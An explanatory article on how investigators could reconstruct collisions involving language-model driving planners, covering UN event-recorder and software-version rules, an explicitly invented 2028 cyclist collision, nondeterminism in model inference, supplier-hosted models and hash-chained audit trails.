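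According to Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, the UN group working on the data recorder aimed to record system status and failures in a way that can establish the cause of any crash, as well as the status of the system and the driver. An amendment that the drafting group accepted this spring requires images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let investigators retrieve the data through a publicly standardised interface, whether the carmaker stores them in the car or elsewhere.

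These records can establish a cause in the everyday sense, such as a failed sensor or a passenger who didn't take over when asked. If everything worked but the planner chose badly, the records show the choice and its result.

The closest thing to a duty to explain a collision applies before approval. In May, SAE International proposed guidance for collisions during a carmaker's road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The carmaker would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation. If the system contributed to the collision, the carmaker would also have to show how it had dealt with the cause. Collisions after the cars go on sale would fall under in-service reporting.

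Even this proposal wouldn't require anyone to explain how a model computed its decision. A carmaker might report that its training data contained few cyclists emerging from behind vans, that it added 4,000 examples, and that the failure no longer occurred in simulation. An authority could reasonably accept this as evidence of a repair, but it still wouldn't know how the old weights had produced the bad decision, or whether the retrained model had learned to handle only those examples.

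In October, Japan presented a paper on systems in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. It listed limited visibility into decisions, problems with reproducibility and difficulty finding the root causes of accidents (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Japan proposed identifying the main issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

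### How a software number identifies an approved version

Cars receive software updates after they are sold, so investigators also need to know which version was running. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to manage updates and document their effect on approvals. It uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation concerned. According to the text in Glama's *UN R156*, the carmaker defines the RXSWIN, which represents the software relevant to approval under that regulation.

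Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, gave "R79SWIN 0024" as an example of a number for steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers. The carmaker tells the authorities that this number is authorised for cars already on the road, then installs the update. At the car's next periodic inspection, an inspector can check that its software is authorised. Intecs Solutions (2021) notes that the number must be readable from the vehicle and protected against tampering. Approval documents must remain available for at least ten years after the vehicle type goes out of production, according to the copy of the regulation at Lexploria.

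For a driving system, the number would begin "R185SWIN". The carmaker assigns this number, so it doesn't change automatically when a weight changes, as a fingerprint of the weight file would. Investigators therefore need the carmaker's register to find out which files a number stands for. It isn't settled who can see that register. The UN's software-update group was asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access (GlobalAutoRegs).

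The link between the number and the software is less clear for a learned system. A document on end-to-end AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, asks regulators to clarify what the number identifies when the weights, calibration, base model or dataset changes. A UN document on AI in vehicles partly answers this by treating a retrained model as a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156.

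The Netherlands proposed in October that carmakers run a management system for AI, covering data, testing and changes, partly to avoid re-approval of model updates (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Changing a model's weights without a new approval would let carmakers correct faults sooner, but investigators would depend more on carmakers' internal records to tell one version from the next.

### An invented collision

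The following incident is invented. In March 2028, a car approved under Regulation 185 is driving a passenger through a town at 50 km/h. Its planner is a language model that the carmaker fine-tuned with an adapter and installed on the car's computer. Twice a second, other software gives the planner a short text describing the scene and the past minute, and the planner picks one of twelve manoeuvres. A delivery van blocks the lane ahead. The planner chooses PASS LEFT, and the car pulls out, brakes late and hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks a wrist.

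Whether the recorder saves anything depends on its triggers. If the car weighs 1,800 kg, the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg, and both are travelling at 15 km/h when they meet, the collision slows the car by only about 1.4 km/h. A trigger based solely on a large change in the car's speed would miss it. In this example, the hard braking triggers the recorder. The investigators then find the following:

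| Question | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving? | Data recorder | The system, with no fault and no request for the passenger to take over |
| What could the cameras see? | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the trigger | The cyclist was visible before the car pulled out |
| Which version had approval? | R185SWIN 0031 and the authority's files | The version installed in the car |
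| Which weights ran? | The carmaker's register and fingerprints of the files in the car | Adapter 12, unaltered |
| What did the planner receive? | The carmaker's own log | A text that mentioned the cyclist, and a one-way sign from 31 seconds earlier |
| Can they reproduce the choice? | 1,000 replays on an identical computer | PASS LEFT every time |
| Why did the planner choose it? | None | Unknown |

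The planner's input is essential because the images don't show the one-way sign. At 50 km/h, the images before the trigger cover about 97 metres of road, but the car had passed the sign some 430 metres back, in a street it had since left. The carmaker had chosen to log the planner's text, which takes little space. At 2 kilobytes per input, the 28 inputs in a 14-second window need 56 kilobytes.

With the exact input and the right weights, the investigators can experiment. When they delete the line about the one-way sign, the planner chooses WAIT. When they replace it with a line of the same length about a speed limit, the planner still chooses WAIT. Deleting the van's hazard lights instead doesn't change the original decision. The old sign therefore mattered to this decision, perhaps because the planner treated the new street as one-way too.

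This useful finding required only black-box access. The carmaker could fix the problem immediately by having the software that writes the description drop signs from streets the car has left. The safety case presumably claimed that the car gives way to oncoming cyclists, so the investigators can also show which claim failed.

They don't know why the planner gave more weight to the sign than to a cyclist mentioned in the same text. An attribution graph might show some of the steps, but it could leave out the one that mattered. They also don't know which training examples taught the planner to rely on old signs, and they can't list the other outdated details that might have the same effect, such as a green light two junctions back. The carmaker has to write new tests to find those.

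### Why the same input can give different outputs

The replays agreed because the car's computer handled one request at a time, with fixed software that always took the most probable token. On a shared server, the last of these precautions isn't enough. Rounding can still change the scores, just as it can change the weights when a developer repeats the training. If a computer kept only three significant digits, it would get two different totals for the same numbers:

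1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 1.00 (adding from left to right)

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004) = 1.02 (adding the small numbers first)

In the first line, each small number disappears in rounding. In the second, the small numbers add up to 0.016 before the 1.00 is added. If this sum were the score for PASS LEFT and the score for WAIT were 1.01, the order of addition would determine whether the car pulled out. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a language model does billions of additions for each token, and two scores are sometimes almost equal.

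A server changes the order because it processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the fastest way to split up the sums for a batch of that size. The same request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at a busy moment than at a quiet one, and the customer cannot see or control this.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", a small difference of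 the kind that can change the rest of an answer.

The researchers rewrote the software to split up each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly because the fixed method isn't the fastest for every batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. An investigator replaying a crash might accept a delay of about 60%, but a supplier serving millions of customers would have to pay for more processors.

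Lack of repeatability is also a problem before approval. EU slides on CIRCABC, the EU's document-sharing site, list it as one reason why end-to-end driver-assistance systems may not meet the existing UN rules for driver assistance. The document on gaps in Regulation 185 suggests that track tests should check whether a car stays within safe limits, instead of requiring it to follow the same path each time. It also calls for guidance on how many times to repeat a simulation and how much the results may vary. These proposals make sense for any system whose sensors never receive exactly the same input twice, though the runs could still miss a rare bad path.

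### When a supplier hosts the model

Suppose the car's planner sends unusual scenes to a larger model on a supplier's server, which recommends a manoeuvre. Delays like those in Talk2Drive make this a poor design for urgent decisions, but a carmaker might use it when the car is moving slowly and the road is blocked. Using the remote model makes the investigators' task harder in two ways.

Rounding is the less serious problem. If the server recommends PASS LEFT in 970 of 1,000 replays and WAIT in the other 30, its choice isn't stable on that input, and a single run with an edited input proves little. The investigators need more runs, but they can still compare rates. If PASS LEFT falls from 97% to 2% when they delete the old sign, the sign clearly mattered.

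Reconstructing an incident is much harder if the supplier has since retrained the model, edited its standing prompt or replaced it under the same name, as Xiaomi did with a model in September 2026. Investigators cannot reliably infer how the old version behaved from replays on the new one, however many they run.

| | Model installed in the car | Model on a supplier's server |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The carmaker, through a controlled update | The supplier, perhaps without telling the carmaker |
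| What the software number covers | The files in the car | Uncertain, because the number in the car can stay the same |
| Whether replays agree | Yes, with the same files, computer and settings | Only with repeatable software and an unchanged version |
| Evidence a year later | Investigators can copy the files from the car | The supplier has to have kept the old version |

Regulation 156 defines the software number in terms of the car's electronic control system. The approval authority should decide whether a model in a remote data centre belongs to that system before the first car is sold. A carmaker could require the supplier to keep old versions, announce changes in advance, and return the model's fingerprint with every answer. It could also ask for the scores of the top two manoeuvres, which take only a few bytes and would show whether the choice was nearly a tie.

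The carmaker can't compute the fingerprint without the weights, so it has only the supplier's word for it. An auditor would have to go to the supplier's premises to check that the server reports the fingerprint correctly.

### What an audit trail can prove

The carmaker's register shows which files a software number stands for, but investigators may also want to know who approved those files and on what evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes recording this in a single log, and free software published with the paper implements part of it. The log covers the choice of base model, training data, fine-tuning, tests, deployment and use. Programs write the technical entries automatically, while people record approvals, statements of compliance and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control).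 Each entry names the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, so an auditor can pick out everything about one version in order.

For the car in the invented collision, the log might contain these entries:

| Date | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2027 | Dataset 14 registered, with 62,000 scenes | Data team's software |
| 9 November | Fine-tuning finished; fingerprint of adapter 12 | Training software |
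| 22 November | 3 collisions in 40,000 simulated meetings with cyclists | Test software |
| 1 December | Waiver for the three collisions, with reasons | Head of safety |
| 10 January 2028 | Adapter 12 released as R185SWIN 0031 | Update software |

To make tampering visible, the software links each entry to the one before it with a hash, the same kind of code as a weight file's fingerprint:

hₙ = SHA-256(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

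SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of the data changes. If someone later altered the test result from three collisions to none, the entry would no longer match its recorded code. An auditor would find the mismatch by recomputing the chain from the beginning.

If one company holds the whole chain, it could change an entry and recompute every later code. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the codes with an outside timestamping service. If the approval authority had received the latest code on 10 January, the carmaker couldn't change any entry made before that date without being caught. No chain can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left an entry out.

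The design also has to balance evidence against privacy and storage. Ojewale and colleagues' software can record hashes of a model's inputs and outputs instead of the text. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved input is the one the model received, but not to recover a lost input. Without the full text, investigators would never have found the one-way sign. But storing everything is impractical, because a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce 720 million planner decisions daily. A carmaker would more likely keep the full inputs for a few minutes and save them when something triggers the recorder.

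Such logs could also help when a supplier won't share its training records with other companies. The supplier can publish a signed reference to a log entry, with the model's version and fingerprint. An auditor can later check that the supplier hasn't changed the entry, without having seen its contents.

Ojewale and colleagues write that the trail provides "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". They illustrate this limit with an imaginary bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail shows which version answered, with which settings and whose approval, but the bank's staff still have to investigate why that customer received that advice. They built a working example but did not test whether auditors with such a trail reach better conclusions.

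The most important entry in the car's case is probably the waiver. It shows that the head of safety released the adapter despite knowing about three simulated collisions with cyclists, which matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible. But those collisions may not have had the same cause as the real one. To find out, the investigators would have to replay the three simulated scenes, look for outdated signs in the planner's input and see whether deleting them changed the planner's choice.
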